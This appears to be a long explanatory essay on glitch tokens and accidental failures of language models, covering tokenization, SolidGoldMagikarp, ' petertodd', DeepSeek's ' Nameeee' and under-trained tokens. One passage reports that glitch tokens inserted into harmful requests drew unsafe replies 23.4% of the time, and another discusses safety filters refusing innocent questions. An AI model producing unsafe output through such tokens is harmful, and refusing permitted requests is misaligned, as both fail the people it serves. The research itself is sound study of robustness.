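# Glitch tokens and accidental triggers: how language models fail when nobody is attacking them

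## How a model reads text, and what it means to fail with no adversary

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model behave abnormally. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which removing a space changes the model's answer. When a user asks about "fort awesome", the model describes an icon library, a collection of small pictures for websites and apps. When the user asks about "fortawesome", it describes a game about building forts.

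Glitch tokens are the best-known case of a wider kind of failure, in which someone sends harmless text, everyone involved wants an ordinary answer, and the system produces something else. The cause can also be a message that stops mid-sentence, a word that the software splits in an odd place, a loop of repeated text, or a safety filter that flags an innocent question. People can run into these failures during routine work. Tang and colleagues point out that a glitch token may appear in a product name, a database field or an identifier in program code, and that a wrong reply can then pass into other software that uses it. They cite reports of glitches in models as recent as GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.

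### From text to tokens

A language model works with numbers, so a separate program called the tokenizer first converts text into numbers. It cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a few bytes of one character. Each token has a numeric ID in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The ten models that Tang and colleagues tested have vocabularies of 32,000 to about 262,000 entries.

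OpenAI's guide to the message format of gpt-oss, a family of models that anyone can download, prints the sequence of token IDs for an example that includes the question "What is 2 + 2?". Matching the IDs to the text gives 4827 for "What", 382 for " is" (the token includes the space), 220 for a space on its own, 17 for "2", 659 for " +", and then 220 and 17 again. So a space is sometimes part of the same token as the text after it and sometimes a separate token. Neighbouring characters can also change how text is split. Where the model's own reasoning quotes the question, the question mark and the closing quotation mark form one token, 16842.

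Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair of units. The tokenizer applies the same merges to new text in a fixed order, so it always splits a given text the same way, called the text's canonical tokenization. Other token sequences can usually spell the same text, but the tokenizer does not normally produce them. In the opening example, the merges turn "fortawesome" into one token, while the space in "fort awesome" prevents the full merge and leaves ordinary tokens.

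How a text is split into tokens depends on the model as well as the text. Anthropic's *Migration guide*, for programmers moving to newer Claude models, warns that the tokenizer introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may split the same text into up to about 35% more tokens than the earlier one did. A string that is one token in one model may be three or four in its successor, so a glitch in one model may not appear in the next.

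### From tokens to a reply

The model looks up each ID in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. If the vocabulary has V entries and each row holds d numbers, the table is a V × d matrix E, and token i enters the model as row E_i, called its embedding. The ID doesn't show how the token is spelled, since 17 is an arbitrary label for "2". The model's ability to use a token, or even spell it out, depends on how training has shaped that row and the weights that process it.

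The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer updates the list of numbers at every position and mixes in information from earlier positions. After the last layer the model turns the numbers at the final position into a score z_i for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

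p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature. A token that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and about 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the token with the highest score, so "temperature zero" means always taking the most probable token. At higher temperatures, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Either way, it adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again. In OpenAI's example, the visible answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", takes eight such rounds, and a ninth produces a stop token that ends the reply.

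A language model often gives different replies to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting that should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) reports sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition slightly changes the sum, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling. When Thinking Machines fixed the order, all 1,000 replies were identical. Anthropic likewise tells programmers that temperature zero never guaranteed identical outputs, and from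 Claude Opus 4.7 onward its interface rejects any attempt to change the temperature.

A single bad reply may be due to chance, so to show that "fortawesome" causes the trouble, one has to send both spellings repeatedly and compare how often each produces a bad reply.

### Base models, assistants and the chat template

Developers first train a model only to continue text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may add more questions, because many documents that contain a question are lists of questions. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on conversations and on ratings or checks of its replies. The assistant still predicts the next token, but this training has changed which continuations are probable.

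An assistant also has to keep track of who wrote what, although everything reaches it as one long sequence of tokens. The chat template solves this with markers that the user doesn't see. In the format that OpenAI documents, a message begins with a start marker (ID 200006) and the name of a role, such as "user". Another marker separates this heading from the text, and an end marker (200007) closes the message. The software then adds another start marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. For the sum above, it first writes a short piece of reasoning on a channel not meant for the user, then the answer on one that is.

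The markers that separate turns are tokens like any others, with IDs and embeddings, and the model uses them and the surrounding text to track whose turn it is. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without its chat format. An ordinary message that looks unfinished can also make it less clear where one turn ends and the next begins, even when every marker is in place.

A commercial system adds more parts around the model. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, a response can start with reasoning whose text the programmer doesn't receive by default, and safety classifiers for cybersecurity and biology can decline a request. If they do, the programmer's software gets a normal success code and a note that the reply is a refusal. A faulty answer may therefore come from the tokenizer, the network, the sampling step, the template or a filter, and the user often can't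 tell which from the reply alone.

### Whose wishes count

A failure with no adversary is easier to define once it is clear whom the model is supposed to serve, known as its principals. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, names three kinds: Anthropic, operators who build products on the model, and users who talk to it. These kinds are defined by role, so a programmer who builds an app and then chats with it is both operator and user. A web page or e-mail that the model reads is not a principal, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information, not as orders.

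A model's operator and user can want different replies, which is a principal conflict. In Anthropic's example, an airline tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather, perhaps because customers might take a remark about a storm for a forecast of delays, and a customer then asks about the weather. Anthropic wants the model to follow the airline's instruction and tell the customer that it can't discuss the subject. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions, and the gpt-oss format ranks system messages above developer messages and developer messages above user messages.

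A jailbreak is a sharper form of principal conflict, in which a user tries to get output that the developer forbids. When a user asks a model to repeat one word, however, the user, the operator and the developer all want the same result. If the model returns a different word, it fails all three, and ranking the principals would not have helped because they did not disagree. This is a robustness failure, in which an unusual or slightly changed input keeps the model from doing what all its principals want.

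The same glitch token can spoil an innocent request or help a hostile one, so whether a failure involves an adversary depends on the situation rather than the token. In the hostile case, the user and the developer want different things. Tang and colleagues also put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models, and the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them on average. The figure fell to 6.1% when the researchers supplied the same strings as ordinary tokens wherever they had found a working substitute.

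### Three conditions for an accidental trigger

An accidental trigger, as the term is used here, is an input that meets three conditions:

1. The sender acts in good faith: he wants the ordinary reply and is not trying to make the model misbehave.
2. All the principals want the same reply.
3. A small change that keeps the meaning removes the failure.

"Fortawesome" counts as a failure with no adversary if the user simply wants to know about the icon library. No developer or operator has a reason to want the model to describe a fort-building game instead, and changing one space corrects the answer.

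The third condition separates a trigger from a task that is merely too hard. If a model gets a sum wrong however the user phrases it, the model lacks an ability, and the wording didn't cause the failure. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In one of their tests for glitch tokens, Tang and colleagues ask the model to count the characters in a token, and language models have long had trouble counting letters. The researchers respond that each of their models passed this test on at least 80% of its vocabulary, which suggests that most of the failures depend on the particular token. That is reasonable, though some of the failing tokens may just be longer or stranger strings whose characters would be hard to count in any form.

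Whether an edit keeps the meaning depends on the request. The extra space in "fortawesome" is harmless in a question about the icon library, but if the request is to copy the string exactly, the space changes the right answer and the test proves nothing. Anyone who can run the model directly can use a stricter test that keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens. Tang and colleagues replaced the single ID of a glitch token with the IDs of several ordinary tokens that spell the same bytes, and in most cases the model then handled the string correctly. Since the text was unchanged, the fault in those cases must have been in how the model received it.

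The second condition is harder to judge when a safety filter blocks a harmless question, because the developer did want a filter. The developer's own rules help here. If they allow the question, the refusal is a false refusal, and both the developer and the user wanted an answer.

Curiosity makes the first condition less clear-cut. The forum LessWrong defines glitch tokens as tokens that cause anomalous output, and its *Glitch Tokens* page lists more than a dozen posts on them, many by people who fed such strings to models on purpose to see what would happen. People who hope for a strange reply are not acting in good faith in quite the sense above, but they still meet the second condition. A request to repeat a string has one right answer, the developer and the operator have no objection to it, and the people asking are not trying to get around anyone's instructions. Their results also apply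 to people who come across the same string by accident, because the model receives the same token IDs from both groups if the rest of the prompt is the same.

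## The discovery of SolidGoldMagikarp and what the models did

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins found glitch tokens by accident, as they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (2023). In January 2023 they were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, working on a tool that finds prompts that lead a model to a chosen reply. The tool relies on tokens with related meanings having similar embeddings. To examine this, they grouped the embeddings of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

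Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the token embeddings using k-means clustering, which starts with a chosen number of centre points. It assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Most of the groups made sense. But when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token closest to each centre, they kept finding the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", and these tokens rarely belonged to that centre's group.

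Many of the strange tokens lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, " SolidGoldMagikarp" is 0.063 from that average, while the typical token is about 1.0 away. In a follow-up post, *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found the same pattern in the smallest GPT-2 but the reverse in the largest, GPT-2 XL, where the strange tokens tend to lie farthest from the average.

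A web search for the strings found little, so they asked ChatGPT, which treated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as the word "distribute". Other people saw this independently. The Twitter thread *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?* dates from 2 February 2023, three days before the first post appeared. In it, one participant reported that ChatGPT and the related model text-davinci-003 reliably said "distribute", while text-davinci-002 said "disperse".

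### What came back

Rumbelow and Watkins wrote twelve versions of one request, "Please can you repeat back the string '...' to me?", and put the strange tokens into them. They sent most of these to davinci-instruct-beta, an early version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, because ChatGPT had no temperature setting and kept changing. They set the temperature to zero. The replies failed in several ways:

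| Symptom | Example | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Another word in place of the token | " SolidGoldMagikarp" came back as "distribute" | ChatGPT |
| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" came back as "The string is 'SpaceEngineers'." | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Evasion | "I can't hear you." | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" brought the reply "You're a jerk." | davinci-instruct-beta |
| Wrong spelling | "oreAndOnline" came back as "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" | davinci-instruct-beta |
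| Varying output at temperature zero | " guiActiveUn" brought "You are not a robot." and "You are a banana." about equally often | davinci-instruct-beta |

ChatGPT usually stopped after the opening quotation mark. With some long glitch tokens that contain shorter ones, it copied the string up to where the shorter glitch token began.

The table gives the range of symptoms but not how common each one was. Rumbelow and Watkins generated many thousands of replies and published the striking ones, and they rarely ran the same prompt more than 15 times. They do give a rough frequency for one oddity, the string " newcom", which appeared in about 15% of the replies. It is a fragment of "newcomer" that the models could repeat without trouble. GPT-2 and GPT-J did not show this pattern.

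Small changes to the request, such as swapping single quotation marks for double ones or "Please can you" for "Can you please", could also produce an entirely different reply. Even the same prompt could give different replies at temperature zero. Rumbelow and Watkins attributed this to rounding errors changing which token ranked first when the top tokens were almost equally likely.

To find out how many tokens were affected, they asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat every token in the vocabulary. A program compared the replies with the originals and ruled out all but a few thousand tokens. They then gave ChatGPT the remaining tokens to copy out in lists of 50. Both models had trouble with 374 tokens, or 0.7% of the vocabulary. They judged about 133 of these "truly weird" and 241 "merely confused". The confused tokens are often parts of familiar words that seldom stand alone, such as "bsite",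 which ChatGPT returned as "website". Sorting tokens into the two groups took judgement, and they call their definition fuzzy.

Rumbelow and Watkins's best evidence that the tokens themselves cause the failures comes from a simpler experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-J. These are base models, which don't reliably follow a direct request to repeat something, so each prompt gave three strings, each followed by its copy, and then a fourth string to copy. GPT-J copied only 17 of 85 glitch tokens, but it copied all 100 randomly chosen English words and all 100 nonsense strings of letters and digits. The smallest GPT-2 copied 18 of the glitch tokens, 82 of the words and 89 of the nonsense strings. GPT-2 XL copied 43 of the 85 glitch tokens, still a much lower rate than for words (98 of 100) or nonsense strings (94 of 100).

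The nonsense strings are a useful control because they were at least as meaningless as the glitch tokens. The tokenizer cuts such strings into short, common pieces, which the models could copy one after another. A glitch token reaches the model as a single unfamiliar item, so the model has no pieces to copy.

### The change of 14 February 2023

On 14 February 2023, nine days after the first post, ChatGPT began to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" correctly. Rumbelow and Watkins added a note that OpenAI appeared to have patched the problem, though davinci-instruct-beta still malfunctioned.

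Watkins later doubted that there had been a patch and, in *′ petertodd’’s last stand* (2024), thought it more likely that OpenAI had replaced the model behind ChatGPT around that day with one that used a new vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. The new tokenizer splits " SolidGoldMagikarp" into five common pieces, " Solid", "Gold", "Mag", "ik" and "arp". The change of vocabulary would therefore have fixed the old glitch tokens even if OpenAI hadn't intended it to.

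Davinci-instruct-beta also changed. Early in 2023, it answered a request to repeat "?????-?????-" with the same obscene insult every time. When Watkins tried again late that year, it gave the insult in only about 3% of attempts and repeated the string correctly in the rest. This disproved his earlier conclusion that GPT-3 was incapable of producing that token. OpenAI shut down all the GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can rerun the original prompts.

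### " petertodd"

Watkins gave the token " petertodd" far more attention than the rest. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (Watkins and Rumbelow, 2023) identifies it as the online handle of a Bitcoin developer. After typing polite requests into davinci-instruct-beta, Watkins tried a ruder one: "Please repeat the string ' petertodd' back to me immediately!" Watkins reports that at temperature zero, about half the replies spelled out in hyphenated capitals that nothing is fair in this world of madness, and the other half were a capital N followed by a long run of lowercase n's.

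This was an unusually eerie failed repetition. In *The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) then asked the models for poems, folk tales, word associations and interviews, mostly at temperature 0.7. Many of the results were bleak. When he asked davinci-instruct-beta 250 times which character from the Bible was most closely related to " petertodd", it named Satan 75 times and Judas Iscariot 22 times. Asked the same question about Harry Potter, it named Voldemort 89 times and Albus Dumbledore 25 times.

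Text-davinci-003, another version of GPT-3, instead settled on the priest Melchizedek for the Bible and the helpful android Data for Star Trek. When Watkins had it write 2,000 poems about " petertodd", only 12 mentioned the name. More than half mentioned " Leilan", a character from a Japanese mobile game whose name is also a glitch token. The poems were mostly about courage, wisdom and beauty.

This material is much weaker evidence than a failed repetition, though readers may be tempted to see a personality in it. A program can check whether a model repeated a string correctly, but readers of a poem decide which themes count after they have seen the text, and they remember the striking ones. The questions also steer the replies. A request to name a character from a famous story leaves only a few well-known choices, and some of them are villains. In one case Watkins added two lines that the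 model had written about " petertodd" to the prompt and got still more extreme text back. He acknowledges that one of his interview prompts set up its sinister reply.

Some of his results have proper controls. He asked text-davinci-003 "What do you get when you cross petertodd with language?", and about 35% of the replies mentioned artificial intelligence. The figure was around 4% with the made-up name "petertogg" and 6% with " gmaxwell", a glitch token from another Bitcoin developer's handle. The second control is more informative because it makes it unlikely that just any glitch token with a similar history would have had the same effect. So text-davinci-003 did link " petertodd" with AI, at least in reply to this question. The result doesn't explain the link, and it isn't evidence that the token was also linked to the darker themes that davinci-instruct-beta produced.

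### New vocabulary, new glitch tokens

The new vocabulary had its own glitch tokens. In *SmartyHeaderCode*, Yedidia (2023) looked through tokens 98,000 to 99,999, near the end of the list, where the longer and rarer entries tend to be. Yedidia excluded tokens with punctuation and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat and spell the rest. Only three were hard or impossible to repeat: "SmartyHeaderCode", "APolynomial" and " davidjl". GPT-4 mostly responded as if they weren't there, while GPT-3.5 tended to make something up. For example, at temperature zero GPT-3.5 returned "SmartyHeaderCode" as "AndHashCode".

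There were many more tokens, often names from computer programs, that the models repeated correctly but sometimes misspelled when asked to spell them. Spelling is harder because the model has to know which letters a token contains, so a spelling mistake alone is weaker evidence that a token is broken. One reader of the post could not reproduce two of the three failures with GPT-3.5, but Yedidia then reproduced them with a slightly different prompt. Another reader searched further back in the list and found more than a dozen other candidates.

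" davidjl" is the only one of the three that was also a glitch token in the old vocabulary. Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, collected cases in which GPT-4 read it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". Waligóra (2024), in *AnomaLLMy*, ran a much wider automatic search of GPT-4's vocabulary and flagged 413 major and 65 minor anomalies. That search looked for tokens that made the model's next-word predictions uncertain, which is a sign of a problem but does not show that the model fails to repeat the token.

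Yedidia also suspected that the failures came from very unlikely text in general, and that single odd tokens were just the easiest way to produce it. To test this, he built a string for GPT-2 by repeatedly choosing the least likely next token, leaving out the known glitch tokens. GPT-2 garbled this string when asked to repeat it, but copied an equally long string of random letters perfectly. He called the result suggestive, but found no convincing equivalent for GPT-4.

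### DeepSeek and " Nameeee"

The most thorough of these informal surveys covers DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, and R1, a model built on it that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, Henry (2025) started with V3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and removed those with non-standard characters, including nearly all the Chinese ones. That left 70,698. He asked V3 twice to repeat each token, wording the request slightly differently each time, and had a program save every reply that didn't match. He then discarded harmless mismatches, such as extra spaces, by hand and explored the rest.

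The strangest find was " Nameeee". When asked to repeat it, V3 produced an arrow, an emoji or the letters "MR", among other things. When the prompt gave some context, the model replaced the token with something that fitted. It answered "Who is John Nameeee?" with descriptions of John McCain and John the Baptist, and turned "What's Nameeee plus Nameeee?" into "one plus one". Other failures were easier to understand. V3 repeated "CHANTABILITY" as "MERCHANTABILITY", the word it comes from, much as "bsite" had become "website" two years earlier.

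R1 sometimes treated " Nameeee" as the hidden marker that ends its reasoning, which the older models could not have done. Its reasoning then broke off, and it lost track of where it was in its reply.

The survey leaves out almost half the vocabulary. A reader also pointed out that the quotation marks in Henry's prompts can merge with the start of a token, so that the tokenizer splits the string differently and the glitch token never reaches the model. DeepSeek's models sometimes fell into endless repetition even without a glitch token in the conversation, which makes it risky to blame a token for a loop seen once. Henry could not reproduce one odd output, from the token "Espesye", so it is weaker evidence than the replies to " Nameeee", which came up repeatedly.

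### GPT-5 and later

OpenAI has since moved to a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, which also contains glitch tokens. In September 2025, GPT-5 answered a request to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" with a Malayalam word that means "people". The reply was in the wrong language and script but had nearly the right meaning, so the model must have learned something about the token.

A broader test used about 50 Chinese tokens, many of them phrases from gambling and adult websites. GPT-5 tried four times to translate each one and name its language. It got some right every time and others wrong every time. Claude 4, which has a different vocabulary, translated all of them correctly, so the phrases were not too obscure to translate.

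Evidence from 2026 is thinner. The reports about Claude Opus 5 concern unfinished messages rather than rare tokens. In October, AndroidInsider.ru's *Нашли слово, которое ломает ChatGPT на Android* relayed the account of a woman who asked ChatGPT to translate a sentence into Serbian during a doctor's appointment. The sentence contained "полупозвонок", a Russian medical term for a malformed vertebra, and she said ChatGPT replied with three screens of nonsense. The journalist tried the word on his own phone and got a normal translation. He suggests a glitch token could be to blame but doesn't check how the tokenizer splits the word. ChatGPT's replies vary between attempts, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault or given the two people different models, so this one report can't establish that the word was the cause.

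## How tokens enter a vocabulary without being learned

Developers fix a model's vocabulary before they train the model. They use a separate program to make tokens out of frequent strings in a sample of text, often much smaller than the text the model will later train on. During training, the model has to learn a useful embedding for every token, perhaps from different text. A string that was common in the sample but rare or absent in the training text becomes an under-trained token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested two dozen open models and found such tokens in all of them.

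### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

Chizhov, Bogomolov and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, give the procedure for building a BPE vocabulary as a few lines of pseudocode. In words, it goes like this:

1. Start with a vocabulary of the smallest units, usually the 256 possible bytes, and split the text into them.
2. Count every pair of neighbouring tokens.
3. Add the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and record the merge in a list.
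4. Replace that pair with the new token throughout the text.
5. Go back to step 2 until the vocabulary reaches its planned size.

The procedure adds tokens and never removes any, so a short token stays in the vocabulary even after longer ones have replaced it in the text.

Suppose the whole text consists of "lynx" eight times, "lye" three times and "lyn" once, where someone mistyped "lynx". The starting units are the five letters l, y, n, x and e, and merges never cross from one word to the next. If the vocabulary has room for nine tokens, the procedure makes four merges:

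| Merge | Pair counts beforehand | New token | Count when new | Count at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | l+y 12, y+n 9, n+x 8, y+e 3 | ly | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | ly+n 9, n+x 8, ly+e 3 | lyn | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | lyn+x 8, ly+e 3 | lynx | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | ly+e 3 | lye | 3 | 3 |

The token "lyn" occurs nine times when the procedure creates it. The next merge turns eight of these into "lynx", leaving only the one in the typo. The tokenized text then contains "lynx" eight times, "lyn" once and "ly" never, but a model trained on it would still have an embedding table row for each of the three.

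Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measure this effect with a ratio:

R = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂)

The ratio is F₁/(F₁ + F₂), where F₁ is how often the token occurs in the fully encoded text and F₂ is how often the longer tokens built from it occur. For "lyn" the ratio is 1/(1 + 8), or about 0.11, and for "lynx" it is 1. Useful tokens such as "re" can also have a low ratio, because they occur mostly inside longer tokens, so Sun and colleagues also check how varied a token's neighbours are. Many different tokens can follow "re", but only a few endings can follow " includ". Using both tests, they class about 10% of the tokens in some widely used vocabularies as leftovers.

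### Leftovers in real vocabularies

GPT-2's vocabulary contains the token " practition", but it also contains " practitioner" and " practitioners", which absorb nearly every occurrence. A LessWrong member searched OpenWebText, an open recreation of GPT-2's training text, and found only 13 examples of " practition" as a separate token. They were mostly misspellings, words broken across two lines, and rare forms such as "practitioning". Before that search, Watkins and Rumbelow had tried in 2023 to find out where the known glitch tokens came from, and thought this one would probably remain a mystery.

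A misspelling can bring the leftover back because of the order of merges. GPT-2's tokenizer splits " practitionerr" into " practition" and "err", not into " practitioner" and "r". Token IDs in GPT-2 follow the order of the merges, so "err" (8056) is formed before " practitioner" (32110). By the time the tokenizer reaches the merge that would make " practitioner", the "er" is already part of "err".

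IDs can also suggest how often a fragment occurs by itself. " TheNitrome" is token 42089 and " TheNitromeFan" is 42090. Once the first token existed, joining it to "Fan" was the most frequent merge available, so "Fan" must have followed the fragment nearly every time. The same thing happens in other languages. In the vocabulary of Qwen, a family of Chinese open models, Sun and colleagues found that the token for a four-character idiom meaning "confusing" comes directly after the token for its first three characters, which mean nothing alone.

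Tokenizers still need some leftover tokens to build longer ones. "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, but the tokenizer has to form it before it can form "Infrastructure". When Tang and colleagues deleted the merge that produces "rastructure", "Infrastructure" split into three tokens and began to fail their tests.

A leftover token isn't necessarily a glitch token. The LessWrong member found that GPT-2 handled " volunte" normally, presumably because the fragment appears often enough for the model to learn it. The vocabularies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o also contain " practition", but those models were trained on far more text, so even a rare misspelling may occur often enough to be harmless.

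### Usernames, log files and shop pages

Many of the most famous glitch tokens are whole names that occur very often in very few places. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, describe the condition for entering a vocabulary as a threshold. A string t becomes a token if its count in the tokenizer's text C is high enough:

freq_C(t) ≥ θ

The threshold θ depends on the size of the vocabulary. The formula is a simplification, because each merge in real BPE changes which pairs are available next, but it shows that all the occurrences can come from one place. If θ is 1,000 and the rest of the text contains a string 200 times, one website that repeats it 800 times is enough to make it a token. Jain and colleagues use this effect to infer which datasets went into a tokenizer. Most of the evidence comes from rare strings, because common ones would have become tokens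 anyway.

Watkins and Rumbelow had done something similar by hand, searching the web for each glitch string. They traced " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and " davidjl" to a chart of the most active members of r/counting, a Reddit forum where people post ever-larger whole numbers. Ten tokens came from files of the game Kerbal Space Program, and others from Minecraft logs and the source code of online shops. A group that includes " Leilan" came from the Japanese mobile game Puzzle & Dragons. Three tokens are parts of the Japanese spelling of the English word "thirty-one". According to a reader, they come from a section of the same game that was sponsored by the ice-cream chain Baskin-Robbins and full of jokes about the chain's 31 flavours.

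A web search shows where a string is common today, but it can't prove that the text used to train OpenAI's tokenizer included the pages where it appears. In the OpenWebText search, the token "@#&" appeared in 25 of the 20,610 files. In 24 of them it occurred at most four times, as part of a censored swear word. The remaining file contained it 3,299 times, in a script for a Minecraft add-on. A token made of 64 alternating "Ã" and "Â" characters, a common sign of garbled text, occurred 9,468 times, always on pages from the Internet Archive. GPT-2 also has tokens for runs of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 of these characters, because BPE can merge a repeated string with itself, doubling its length each time.

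The search found no trace of "?????-?????-", whose origin is still unknown. The token ".[" was on the list of glitch tokens but occurred in 20,604 of the 20,610 files, mostly in references on Wikipedia, which seems to contradict the idea that glitch tokens are simply rare. Watkins and Rumbelow had regarded punctuation tokens like this as borderline cases, so it may not have belonged on the list. OpenWebText is a recreation of GPT-2's training data, so its counts only estimate what GPT-2 saw.

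The developers of StarCoder2, an open family of code-writing models, published the text behind its tokenizer, so researchers can trace unusual tokens to their sources. Land and Bartolo traced several very long tokens to one document that shows how long a variable name can be in the programming language Java. The document's author made the name from the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum" but misspelled "ipsum" as "ipum", so the tokens are unlikely to be useful anywhere else. Another token, "Ostschwizertütsch", which refers to a Swiss German dialect, came from one file of answers to a word game.

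Fragments of the long variable name also remain in the vocabulary, and Chizhov and colleagues found that many of them look under-trained too. They then built their own tokenizer and recorded how many code repositories (separate projects) contained each merged string. A token can't appear in more projects than the fragments it is built from, so if a fragment occurs in only one project, every token built from it does too. Tokens from a single project, such as "PHPFHIR", already appeared among the first 5,000 merges.

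The kind of junk tokens in a vocabulary depends on the text used to build it. Chizhov and colleagues looked at the 2% of tokens in each model that seemed most likely to be under-trained. In StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens were all or part of a variable or function name. In Qwen2.5 Coder, which has a vocabulary three times as large, 0.1% were, and 93% were words or characters in non-Latin scripts.

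### Tokens that hold part of a character

Computers usually store text in UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter and two to four bytes for most other characters. Thirteen of the 256 possible bytes never occur in valid UTF-8, so a vocabulary that starts from all 256 has 13 entries that never appear in ordinary text.

Byte-level BPE also ignores character boundaries. The Hindi letter "ट" consists of the bytes E0 A4 9F, and the Chinese character "能" of E8 83 BD. A vocabulary may have one token for E0 A4 and another for 9F E8 83 BD. Neither is readable text alone, but one after the other they spell "ट能". *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports 1,224 such incomplete tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 and 2,956 in Command R's 255,000.

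Jang and colleagues suspected that these tokens depend heavily on their neighbours, because the same stray byte can complete many unrelated characters. To test this, they built phrases from two incomplete tokens whose characters belong to different scripts, a combination that a model has probably never seen. They took the tokens only from the better-trained half of each vocabulary, to rule out ordinary under-training as the cause of any failures. They compared these phrases with similar ones built from complete tokens that seemed about equally well trained. Each model got four prompts per phrase, and a phrase counted as a failure only if the model reproduced it in none of the four.

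They then repeated the test with the same incomplete-token phrases, but split them between characters instead of in the middle of a character. The table gives the share of phrases that failed. Each figure is based on 100 phrases, or 71 for Mistral Nemo.

| Model | Two incomplete tokens | Two complete tokens | Same phrases, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 48% | 0% | 5% |
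| Exaone 3.0 | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The last column is the strongest evidence because the text is identical and only the split differs. The failure rate fell in four of the five models, even though the new split should, if anything, have made the task harder, since it uses more tokens and the tokenizer would never produce it. One of those four, Exaone, still failed 50% of the time, so incomplete tokens can't be the whole problem there.

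Command R did slightly worse with the new split, and nobody knows why. The reason doesn't seem to be that 81 of its 100 phrases combined Hebrew with Korean. When Jang and colleagues tested 38 such phrases on Llama 3.1, the new split reduced the failures from 32 to 20.

These failures differ from the one that " SolidGoldMagikarp" caused because each token was fairly well trained, but the model hadn't learned the combination. Few people would type such a phrase by accident, since it has to join particular characters from two scripts without a space. It could happen in usernames, and one of the four prompts used a list of them.

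### Reserved entries and spam in gpt-oss

Developers also add some tokens by hand, such as chat template markers or spare entries for later use. These can remain untrained because they don't appear in the training text. In Command R, Land and Bartolo found more than 1,400 hand-added emoji tokens that the tokenizer never produces. The vocabulary of OpenAI's open models has 201,088 tokens, according to *gpt-oss*, the document that accompanies them. It extends GPT-4o's vocabulary with markers for the chat format.

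Anyone can download gpt-oss and inspect its embeddings. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) calculated the length of every embedding (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). About 936 tokens had a length near 2, while " accordingly" and " code" had lengths above 240. Nearly all of the 936 were reserved entries or bytes that UTF-8 text doesn't use. Finke's explanation is that training shrinks all embeddings slightly at each step, and nothing in the text pushed these back up.

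One of the 936 is an odd sequence of five bytes. Finke suggests that the first two represent a Chinese character in GBK, an older encoding, and the last three represent another in UTF-8. Together the characters would mean "border gate". If that is right, the token comes from text that mixed two encodings.

The vocabulary also contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites. These were already known from GPT-4o, which has the same vocabulary. A reporter quoted in Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* found that most of the longest Chinese tokens were gambling or adult phrases, while the Russian ones reflected the language of government and many of the Japanese ones were ways to say thank you. The reporter attributes the Chinese tokens to the Chinese text available online, where official language and spam crowd out real conversation.

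Many of the spam tokens have embeddings with lengths around 200, although one would expect them to be short like those of the reserved entries. So the spam tokens can't be untouched in the way the reserved entries seem to be. Finke doesn't settle why these embeddings are so long, and a reader objected that length depends on too many things to be conclusive.

The models' answers are better evidence. As the previous section described, GPT-5 translated some of these phrases correctly every time, so those tokens must have appeared in its training data. Finke concludes that the phrases it got wrong every time were probably missing from the training text, but four attempts per phrase can't rule out that they occurred a few times without the model learning them.

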